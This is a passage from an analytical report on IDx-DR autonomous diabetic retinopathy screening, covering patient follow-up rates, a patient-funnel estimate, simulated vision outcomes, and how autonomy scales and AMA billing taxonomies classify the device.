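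This is still useful if those patients did not need a specialist, because the places they gave up went to other people. But the specialists did not schedule more treatment for diabetic eye disease. They scheduled 0.61 treatments a day when the clinic used the results and 0.70 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Human graders put the software's sensitivity at 93.9% and its specificity at 84.0%. At those rates, about 6 of the 331 patients who went home had disease that the software missed. On the other days, a specialist would have examined them. Several of the researchers, including Abràmoff, had ties to the company. The setting was also unusual because the patients were already at an eye clinic. In primary care, patients with a positive result have to go to another appointment, and most of those who drop out do so at that step.

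### Attendance after tests in American clinics

Evidence from ordinary American clinics is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured whether patients at Johns Hopkins had a yearly test, but not what happened afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that got IDx-DR than at the others. An autonomous test counted as the yearly test even if the patient tested positive and never saw a specialist. Huang and colleagues call for a study of how many patients who test positive go on to see one.

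Two other programmes did count visits. At Stanford, 99 of 279 patients with a referral after IDx-DR (35.5%) went to the university's eye institute within 90 days, compared with 14 of 117 (12.0%) in an earlier period when people read all the photographs. These figures exclude patients who went to other eye doctors. At a clinic in St Louis that used EyeArt, 51 of 92 patients (55.4%) attended within a year, though only about a third had done so by three months. The comparison figure of 18.7% comes from earlier patients whose doctors had referred them for a routine examination, so it has the same weakness as the one in ACCESS. The St Louis clinic had also started phoning patients to book the appointment.

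Both programmes counted patients with unusable photographs together with those who tested positive, so the figures cannot show how many people attended after each kind of result. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) classes both programmes as using AI to assist human graders.

Rahmati and colleagues combined six studies and found that AI was associated with higher odds of follow-up (odds ratio 1.89). But they counted either a retinal test or a specialist visit as follow-up, and the Johns Hopkins study, which measured only testing, supplied 17,590 of their 20,108 patients. For specialist visits alone, the odds ratio was 4.04, with a wide confidence interval (1.87 to 8.71).

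The newer review by Leigh and colleagues counts only attendance after a referral. Across its six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.03. This figure matches the earlier one by coincidence, since it is a ratio of probabilities and the earlier one is a ratio of odds. The results vary so much between studies that the average is of little use for predicting the effect at any one clinic. The two studies with the largest gains, ACCESS and St Louis, compared patients who had an abnormal or failed test with patients who had a routine referral.

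The review also overstates the benefit as one additional completed referral for about every four patients screened. The correct figure is one for about every four patients *referred*, a much smaller benefit because most people screened do not need a referral.

A randomised trial in American adults would help, and the protocol *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* describes one. The trial compares an autonomous test with ordinary referral at a community health centre. Trained research assistants take the photographs, so the trial may not show how well busy clinic staff would take them.

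### Pittsburgh: losses when people read the photographs

Many patients can miss follow-up in programmes where ophthalmologists read the photographs. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,733 tests from 2015 to 2018. Clinic staff took one photograph of each eye, and two ophthalmologists read them. The ophthalmologists recommended an in-person examination after 2,494 tests, but the researchers could confirm a visit within six months for only 770 (31%).

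The programme had tried hard to reach people. Staff phoned patients at least three times, left messages, sent a letter and offered to help with booking. Attendance depended partly on the reason for referral:

| Reason for referral | Seen within six months |
|---|---|
| Moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of macular edema | 182 of 431 (42%) |
| Suspected glaucoma | 228 of 608 (38%) |
| Ungradable or missing photographs | 210 of 851 (25%) |

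The first row is close to the definition of mtmDR. Patients with severe retinopathy were the most likely to attend, but only 34 of the 63 did.

Patients whose photographs had failed were the least likely to see an eye doctor, although many needed to. Of the 317 who did so within a year, 64% had eye disease that the test had not found. More than a third had cataract, 13% had glaucoma and 13% had vision-threatening retinopathy. People who already had trouble seeing may have been more likely to attend, so these rates could be lower among those who stayed away. The figures still support the FDA's instruction that clinics not treat a failed test as a negative one.

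The ophthalmologists reported on about 80% of the tests the same day, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, patients with quick reports were no more likely to attend. This is some evidence that speed alone does not change behaviour. However, the report went to the doctor who had ordered the test, and the programme then had to contact the patient, so staff did not have the chance to discuss the result with the patient during the visit.

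Attendance was 36% at clinics in the university's own health system and 6% at federally qualified health centers, which serve many poorer patients. Missing records may explain part of this gap, because the researchers looked for visits in the university's own system.

### From 100 patients to treatment

These figures make it possible to estimate where patients drop out. Suppose 100 people with undiagnosed mtmDR attend primary care clinics that have IDx-DR. The example makes the following assumptions:

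- The clinics offer the test to 58% of patients, and 95% of those accept. Together, these give a testing rate of 55%, about the share of patients who had a yearly eye test at the Johns Hopkins clinics with IDx-DR. That share included examinations by eye doctors, so it is generous to the software.
- 96% of people who take the test get a result, and the software detects 87% of those with mtmDR, as in the trial that led to its authorisation.
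- Half of those with a positive result see a specialist. This is between the 42% in Pittsburgh and the 64% in ACCESS.
- 26% of those who see a specialist keep up with the eye care they need. This estimate comes from Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, who also assume that 95% of people accept the test.

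| Step | People left | Lost at this step | Final number if this step lost nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic offers the test | 58 | 42 | 10 |
| Patient accepts | 55 | 3 | 6 |
| Software gives a result | 53 | 2 | 6 |
| Software detects mtmDR | 46 | 7 | 7 |
| Patient sees a specialist | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| Patient keeps up with eye care | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Only 6 of the 100 people reach the end. The largest number, 42, are lost at the start because nobody offers them the test. The last step loses the largest share, about three-quarters of the people who reach it. Fixing that step alone would raise the final number from 6 to 23.

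The two steps that depend on the software together lose 9 people. If IDx-DR gave everyone a result and never missed a case, the final number would rise only from 6 to 7. Better software would therefore make less difference than offering the test to more people or helping them attend and stay in treatment.

The 26% is the least certain figure. Channa and colleagues calculated it from other data on how often Americans use eye care. Many people with moderate retinopathy need monitoring more than immediate treatment. The example covers only one year and leaves out the few people who see a specialist after a failed test. The final number would be 5 with the attendance rate from Pittsburgh and 8 with the rate from ACCESS. For the United States as a whole, it would be close to zero, because only about 0.1% of people with diabetes have had an autonomous test.

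### Does the test save sight?

In 2023, Channa and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how well AI screening prevented vision loss, so they simulated it with a model in which people move between stages of disease at assumed rates. After five years in the simulation, 1,535 of every 100,000 people with diabetes had lost some vision with autonomous screening, compared with 1,625 with examinations by eye doctors and 1,637 with no screening. Among 30 million Americans with diabetes, 27,000 fewer people would lose vision with autonomous screening than with examinations by eye doctors.

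The comparison depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It assumes that 95% of people accept an autonomous test but only 20% accept an eye doctor's exam, and that the doctor detects only 33% of cases. It also assumes that 75% of people see a specialist after a positive autonomous test, which is higher than in ACCESS or either of the American programmes that counted visits. Abràmoff was one of the study's four authors. The finding about treatment probably depends less on how the two kinds of test compare. If everyone kept up with treatment for their diabetes and their eyes, vision loss in the autonomous group would fall to 1,167 per 100,000, a much larger improvement than the test alone achieved.

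*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that most economic studies either assume people are as likely to attend follow-up after AI grading as after human grading, or leave attendance out.

Researchers would need to follow about 300,000 people in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the simulated difference in vision loss. The Tanzanian trial was far too small for this, and Cleland and colleagues did not design it to detect a difference in treatment either.

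The best real-world evidence that screening can save sight comes from programmes with human graders. Britain introduced national screening in 2003, and by 2010 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, according to *Save our Sight (SOS)*. Other improvements in diabetes care may have contributed. The British programme tested 82.7% of eligible people in 2018, a far higher share than the Johns Hopkins clinics did with IDx-DR, so an autonomous test with lower attendance might not have the same effect.

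Harm from missed cases is just as hard to measure. The specialist in ACCESS found no missed disease, but there were only about 10 true cases to miss, and the specialist read the same photographs as the software. Neither ACCESS nor the Bangladesh trial followed people with negative results long enough to see whether any lost vision.

ACCESS offers a small hint about false reassurance. After the autonomous test, 57% of participants said they were likely to choose an eye doctor's examination next time, compared with 80% of those in the other group who had already had one. The 80% figure comes from only 15 people, who had already shown they were willing to go, so the difference may have nothing to do with the test.

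## Where the system sits on autonomy ladders

Several groups have proposed autonomy ladders, scales that rank medical AI by how much of a task it does without human supervision. One review puts IDx-DR at full automation, the highest level, but under the American Medical Association's (AMA) definitions it fits best at the lowest of three autonomous levels. The rankings differ because the ladders measure different things, such as who reads the photographs, how wide a range of patients the software can handle, or who has to act on the result.

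### The driving scale

Most medical ladders borrow from the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, drew up for cars. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as six levels, from no automation (level 0) to full automation (level 5). The levels are defined by what the driver, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle each do. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. A level 4 car drives itself without needing anyone to take over, but only within a limited operating domain, such as one city in good weather. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

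IDx-DR also has a limited operating domain, because its authorisation and label restrict which patients and camera model it can be used with. The software can reject poor photographs but can do little else to enforce these limits, so clinic staff have to exclude unsuitable patients.

Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues that a medical operating domain should also consider whether a mistake can be undone. For IDx-DR, that depends on the mistake. An unnecessary referral takes up a patient's afternoon, but a missed case can lead to a year without treatment and some permanent loss of sight.

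### Five levels, and a disagreement about the top one

*When Doctors and AI Interact* names the five levels that Bitterman and colleagues adapted from the driving scale in 2020: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The team's own summary, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, describes the scale as a risk-based model to guide regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on three things:

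- who is responsible for monitoring the patient's condition and responding to it
- whether a clinician is available as a backup decision-maker
- how narrow the medical field, health system and group of patients are

IDx-DR best fits level 4, high automation, because it makes the diagnosis for a narrow group of patients with no clinician standing by to make it instead. Most primary care staff could not read the photographs, so when the software cannot give a result, they can only retake them or refer the patient. This is more like a level 4 car pulling over to the side of the road than a level 3 car handing control to a driver who has to be ready to drive. There is still some case for level 3, conditional automation, because people take over when the software fails to give a result.

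Bitterman and colleagues reserved level 5 for a system that could work autonomously in any medical setting. They doubted that anyone would achieve this safely in the near term, because each new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation. IDx-DR does not meet this standard, since it does not check for other eye diseases such as glaucoma in the photographs it already has.

Yet Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, places IDx-DR at "the most advanced autonomy level (full automation)". This is hard to reconcile with the criteria he then lists, which are much the same as those of Bitterman and colleagues and include the specific context in which the software works. He probably meant that IDx-DR automates one process completely, from photographs to result. That is true, but a system can do one task alone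 and be useless for every other task. Under Bitterman's definition, only a system without that limit would reach level 5.

Shujaat's level 5 covers systems that do everything within a "highly restricted" domain, and his example is a remote screening unit. Bitterman's level 5 excludes systems with such a narrow domain. IDx-DR would not reach Shujaat's level 5 either, because people still take the photographs and carry out the referral.

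IDx-DR partly fits three levels of the radiology scale by Ghuwalewala and colleagues, who do not classify it themselves. At level 3, the software makes diagnoses without supervision under predefined conditions. At level 4, people step in only when the software prompts them, and at level 5 it handles a case from initial diagnosis to written report. Level 3 seems the best fit, since level 4 systems must also cope with a wide variety of images, and IDx-DR works with one camera. The scale also has a contradiction at the top level, because Ghuwalewala and colleagues expect human radiologists to keep making the final decision even after full automation.

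The legal scholar van Kolfschooten would probably grade IDx-DR's autonomy lower. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) calls a system partially automated if it makes the medical decision but needs human input in some cases. Her example is software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a health professional only the borderline ones. IDx-DR also needs human input, though for unreadable photographs rather than borderline disease. In 2024 she considered full automation not yet entirely possible, two years after Wellnhofer had said that IDx-DR achieved it.

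The number or the word "full" therefore tells a reader very little without the name of the scale.

### Who makes the decision about the patient

A simpler approach is to ask whether a clinician or the software makes the clinical decision. Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* describes such a scale by Lyell and colleagues (2021), who examined FDA documents for 49 devices that use machine learning.

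Lyell and colleagues first identified which stage of a clinician's thinking each device took over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, or carrying the decision out. IDx-DR selects a decision. They then graded how independently each device worked. A device is assistive if a clinician has to confirm its findings (23 devices). It provides "autonomous information" if clinicians can use its output, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps, in reaching their own decision (12 devices), and an "autonomous decision" if it completes the clinical task itself (14 devices, including IDx-DR).

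Six of the 49 devices reported whether a patient had a disease. All of them except IDx-DR were assistive, because their instructions left the final decision to a clinician. Most of the other devices in IDx-DR's decision group were triage tools, which flag a scan with signs of a stroke, for example, so that a radiologist reads it sooner. The radiologist will normally read the unflagged scans too, so a patient whose stroke is missed by the tool waits longer for a specialist's reading. When IDx-DR misses retinopathy, no specialist reads the photographs at all, so the two kinds of device carry very different risks despite having the same grade.

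The scale is at least easy to apply. Two investigators graded the devices independently and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), but less well on the stage of thinking (0.70). They based the grades on each device's intended use in the FDA's documents, so IDx-DR would keep its grade even if a clinic had a specialist read every photograph afterwards.

The developers of IDx-DR also define autonomy by the decision. In *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char give the example of a retinopathy test that provides "a direct diagnostic recommendation" without human interpretation. On this view, software either plays no part in the decision about a patient, informs a clinician who makes it, or makes it alone, as IDx-DR does.

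*Automated and Computer-Assisted Detection, Classification, and Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Abramoff, Leng and colleagues, 2020) describes retinopathy software on separate axes for autonomy, intended use, evidence of accuracy, and design, so a high grade for autonomy does not imply that a system is accurate. Abramoff, Leng and colleagues found little evidence that any combination was better than another, so they did not rank them. This approach is more careful than a single ladder, which tempts readers to treat each higher level as progress.

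### The billing taxonomy

The AMA's scale matters most in practice, because American insurers use the association's billing codes to decide what to pay. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains how an AMA working group wrote the taxonomy, which took effect in January 2022. Abràmoff, who co-wrote the paper, also developed the first autonomous product, so he was helping to explain the category his own product belongs to.

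The taxonomy has three categories. Assistive software points out something relevant in the data and leaves the analysis to a physician. Augmentative software produces a clinically useful measurement, such as an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed heart artery, but a physician still interprets it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

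Retinal testing is the AMA's standard example of the autonomous category. In February 2022, the AMA's coding panel changed "automated" to "autonomous" in the wording of the test's billing code, 92229. One reason, according to Frank and colleagues, is that software can run automatically on every image without anyone judging whether the patient needs it. For example, software might calculate volumes from every chest scan in a hospital, although the results help only some patients. By this reasoning, the retinal test differs partly because the clinic has to judge whether a particular patient needs it before the software analyzes a photograph.

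The label "autonomous" depends heavily on who or what reads the images. Codes 92227 and 92228 cover remote reading by people, while AAPC, an association for medical coders, gives the wording of 92229 as "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". The patient, camera and operator could be the same in all three cases.

The taxonomy divides its autonomous category into three levels, and IDx-DR's level was unclear at first. In a table by Frank and colleagues, Level I covers interpretation, Level II adds recommendations, and Level III adds action. IDx-DR recommends a referral or another test, which suggests Level II by that table. But their written description of Level I, which includes offering options for a physician to act on, fits IDx-DR better. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) still listed the retinal test as autonomous without assigning it a level.

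The AMA revised the definitions in May 2026. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that applicants had struggled with the boundaries between categories, especially between assistive and augmentative. The number of AI codes had also grown, from one when the panel first saw the taxonomy in 2021 to 43 accepted for use by 2028. The new autonomous levels, set out in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, depend on what a physician has to do:

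| Level | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or specific management | Uses judgement to carry out or reject the recommendation |
| II | Recommends management that will go ahead | Has a reasonable chance to stop it first |
| III | Starts management itself | Oversees it and intervenes if necessary |

IDx-DR fits Level I, because it does not book appointments or start treatment. If the clinic ignores a positive result, nothing happens.

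A negative result is harder to place on the AMA's levels. The patient goes home, and the result takes effect without anyone having to act. A physician who distrusts it has to arrange an eye examination anyway. This resembles Level III, where the software's decision stands unless a physician steps in, although IDx-DR has not started any treatment. The AMA's levels work well for software that might do something harmful, such as give too much insulin, but IDx-DR's most serious mistakes leave a patient without care.

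### One test in seven steps

A single label also hides how the work is divided. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who stays accountable. Shujaat similarly proposes grading each function of a system instead of the whole device. For one IDx-DR test, the division looks like this:

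| Step | Who acts | Who could catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Select the patient | Clinic staff, on a physician's order | The physician, when reviewing the result |
| Photograph the retina | Operator | The software's quality check |
| Check image quality | Software | The operator, if they look at the photographs |
| Interpret the photographs | Software | A specialist after a positive result; nobody after a negative one |
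| Decide between referral and another test later | Software, using the company's threshold | A physician with another reason to refer the patient |
| Refer the patient | Clinic staff | Staff who check whether the patient attended |
| Treat the disease | Eye specialist | The specialist, by examining the eye first |

The software does the three middle steps, and people do the rest. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* presents the requirement for a physician's order as a safeguard that keeps patients in their "medical home", the primary care practice that coordinates their care.

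The fraction of steps that are autonomous, three of seven, depends on how the steps are divided, so it doesn't measure how autonomous IDx-DR is. Splitting the referral into explaining, booking and checking would lower the fraction without changing anything in the clinic. The last column is more useful because it shows where a mistake can pass unnoticed. The software can reject a blurred photograph, staff can discover a missed appointment, and a specialist can see that a healthy patient needs no treatment. But if the software accepts a photograph and misses the disease in it, no later step has a person review that photograph.

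The physician's review of the result is only a partial exception. The physician can catch a missed case only if something other than the photographs, such as years of very high blood sugar, makes them suspect one.

### Three outputs with different degrees of autonomy

The degree of autonomy also depends on which result the patient gets. In the trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation, 852 people had a reference diagnosis and submitted photographs to the software. Under the FDA's labelling, a clinic with the same 852 patients would handle them as follows:

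| Output | Patients | What happens next | Errors in the trial | When someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mtmDR not detected | 581 (68%) | Another test, usually after 12 months | 25 people had mtmDR | At the next test, or at an eye examination for another reason |
| mtmDR detected | 238 (28%) | Referral to a specialist | 65 people did not have mtmDR | At the specialist's examination |
| No result | 33 (4%) | Another attempt or a referral | No diagnosis to be wrong | At once |

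A negative result from IDx-DR stands until the next screening, but after a positive result a specialist examines the eye before anyone treats it. When the software gives no result, the clinic has to get a diagnosis another way. IDx-DR is therefore most autonomous when it rules out the need for a specialist, and a wrong negative result means a missed case.

Negative results would make up an even larger share in ordinary clinics, where mtmDR is less common than in the trial. If 10% of patients had mtmDR and everyone got a result, the software would clear about 829 of every 1,000 patients, based on the trial's main accuracy figures. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* similarly estimates that specialists may never see 85% to 90% of people screened. So for most patients, only the software reads their photographs.

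The test is useful partly because specialists don't have to confirm every negative result. If they did, the clinic would be back to remote reading. Having specialists check only the positive results also makes sense because false alarms lead to further examinations, while most people who test negative are free of mtmDR. But these checks prevent unnecessary treatment, while negative results go unchecked even though a check there could prevent blindness. This is tolerable mainly because the missed cases are few and nearly all at the lowest level of mtmDR.

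Clinicians can read some of the images that the AI classifies as normal, rather than all or none of them. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a proposal by Leibig and colleagues in which AI reports on its own only the images that it classifies as normal with high confidence. Clinicians read all the others without seeing the AI's predictions, so that the predictions don't influence them. If a clinician then misses a lesion that the AI is confident about, a warning appears.

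IDx-DR has a single threshold, so a patient who scores just below it gets the same negative result as a patient with no sign of disease. If the software sent borderline negatives to a human reader, the reader would probably find some of the missed cases, since disease at the lowest level of mtmDR is likely to produce scores near the threshold. The clinic would need access to a reader, but only for a fraction of its patients. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how many missed cases are borderline, which the trial paper does not report.

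*The case for delegated AI autonomy* criticises Leibig's proposal for relying too much on the AI's confidence, and argues that the clinical context should also determine which cases the AI handles. IDx-DR's labelling already does this in a crude way, since it directs patients with symptoms or known retinopathy to a specialist however confident the software is about their photographs.

ChestLink, a European product for chest X-rays, limits its autonomy in another way. According to Wellnhofer, the company first analyses a hospital's old X-rays to find out which part of the work the software can safely take over. Radiologists and the company's medical staff then check the software's reports for a period before it reports on its own. IDx-DR's authorisation does not require a supervised period like this. Such a period would reveal problems with local patients or operators before anyone relied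 on a negative result, but a primary care clinic would need to pay someone to read the photographs.

### In, on or out of the loop

People who write about automation often distinguish between a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. A human in the loop has to act before the system's output has any effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but the output takes effect if they do nothing. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can correct an individual decision before it takes effect or soon afterwards.

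A person is in the loop after a positive result, because staff have to make the referral and a specialist has to confirm the disease before treating it. A person is also in the loop when the software gives no result. After a negative result, the physician is on the loop for some purposes, since they can object that the patient has symptoms or should not have had the test. People are out of the loop when the software reads the photographs.

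The screening programme can change this without changing the software. In the Thai programme, specialists read the images after patients had received the software's decision, so they were on the loop even for negative results and could call a patient back. Under the proposal for England, graders would read 10% of the negatives. They would be on the loop for the programme as a whole, but out of the loop for the other 90% of patients with negative results.

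None of the AMA's levels removes human involvement. Even at Level III, the revised taxonomy requires physicians to oversee the software. To oversee an IDx-DR reading, a physician needs either the skill to grade the photographs or someone else's grading to compare with the software's.

The distinction could have legal consequences in Europe. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Van Kolfschooten examines whether patients could use this right to refuse automated medical decisions, and describes the right's scope as heavily disputed. The right would seem more likely to cover a negative retinal result than a positive one, because a specialist makes the next decision about a patient who tests positive. But a clinic could argue that its physician had reviewed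 the result, and a court would then have to decide whether a review without the photographs counted as human involvement.

### Should the label cover only the diagnosis?

Supporters of the narrow definition argue that autonomy concerns only the diagnostic decision. Someone has always had to choose the patient and operate the camera, even when an ophthalmologist read the photographs. IDx-DR replaces the ophthalmologist's interpretation, which takes years of training and is hard to obtain in many places. Abramoff, Tobey and Char describe AI systems as making "decisions of high cognitive complexity", which distinguishes a retinal diagnosis from a thermometer reading. The narrow definition also makes clear which part of the work the company should answer for.

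IDx-DR can be called autonomous even though its developers chose the lesions it detects and the threshold for a positive result. They made those choices before the patient arrived, and none of them looked at that patient's eyes. *When Doctors and AI Interact* raises the objection that no medical software is truly autonomous, because it depends on the many people who contributed to its instructions. But if that earlier work counted as supervision, no software could be autonomous, and the word would no longer distinguish IDx-DR from a program whose output a doctor checks.

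A more serious objection is that the diagnosis achieves nothing on its own. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, argue that people should evaluate medical AI as part of an "intervention ensemble", which includes the knowledge and procedures needed to use it well. They compare medical AI to a drug, which can cure, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, schedule and choice of patient. They also cite research on SepsisWatch, a hospital tool that warns of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). The tool's success depended heavily on nurses who pressed colleagues to respond to its warnings.

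IDx-DR is their main example. They say an evaluation should cover six things: purpose, task, the standard for success, performance in different patient groups, conditions of use, and monitoring. For IDx-DR, they found good evidence about accuracy and about the training and camera it requires. They found no published account of continuing safety checks and no direct evidence that patients benefited. Trials have since measured whether patients attend a specialist, but none has measured whether the test saves sight.

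Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that this is a standard for usefulness. An ophthalmologist who reads photographs from another city also depends on a photographer, a scheduler and a patient who turns up, yet people still credit the ophthalmologist with the whole diagnosis. McCradden and colleagues do not deny that IDx-DR works without a physician reading the images. They argue that a hospital should not buy it, or a regulator judge it, based on the software alone.

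The choice of unit still affects how people behave. *When Doctors and AI Interact* explains that under a scale like Bitterman's, responsibility could pass from the doctor to the designer as automation increases. For IDx-DR, this is reasonable when the software misreads a photograph, and the company has promised to accept liability for its performance. It would be wrong to hold the designer responsible for a referral that nobody sent. A clinic that thinks its "fully autonomous" system handles the whole of screening may also assign too few staff to the work that remains.

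The narrow definition is better for deciding whether IDx-DR is autonomous because it identifies the one thing that separates the system from assistive software. Any description of the system as autonomous should name the task, as in "autonomous detection of mtmDR from photographs". Estimates of how many patients will benefit, or how many staff a clinic will need, should be based on the whole pathway.

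### Is the output a diagnosis?

Some authors accept that IDx-DR works alone but deny that it makes a final diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* states that "autonomous" means without a physician's review at the point of care, and that the software screens a population to find people who need a specialist. Macquarie University's summary likewise says that general practitioners can refer patients with positive findings "for diagnosis and treatment", which implies that the diagnosis comes later. The FDA's required warning combines screening and diagnosis in the phrase "a screening diagnosis only".

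Two American radiology associations made a similar argument after the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging in February 2020. Wellnhofer reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America disputed that IDx-DR was a good model for autonomous AI in their field, because it refers patients to an ophthalmologist and does not recommend treatment. They thought a radiology system working without expert physicians could put patients at much greater risk. The associations have an interest in the answer because they represent doctors whose work such systems might replace, but the difference they point to is real. A false finding on a scan might lead to surgery if nobody checked it, whereas a false alarm from IDx-DR leads to an unnecessary appointment.

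This argument is convincing for positive results. A clinic that called the result a final diagnosis would have misinformed more than a quarter of the people who tested positive in the trial. Nobody should begin treatment based on the software's result alone, and the label does not allow it.

It works less well for negative results, because "screening" suggests that a more thorough test will follow, and these patients get no further test until the next screening round. A human grader in England who marks a set of photographs as clear is also only screening, but the patient returns to routine testing on that grader's judgement. IDx-DR's negative results have the same practical effect. The word "screening" describes the test's purpose and how cautiously a doctor should read a positive result, but it doesn't add a second reader to catch missed disease, such as that of the 25 people the software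 missed in the trial.

The AMA's revised taxonomy largely avoids the dispute because it requires autonomous software either to establish a definitive diagnosis or to recommend specific management. IDx-DR would probably not meet the first condition, but it should meet the second, since a positive result comes with advice to see a specialist and a negative one with advice to repeat the test. A system can therefore count as autonomous for billing even if its positive results need confirmation.
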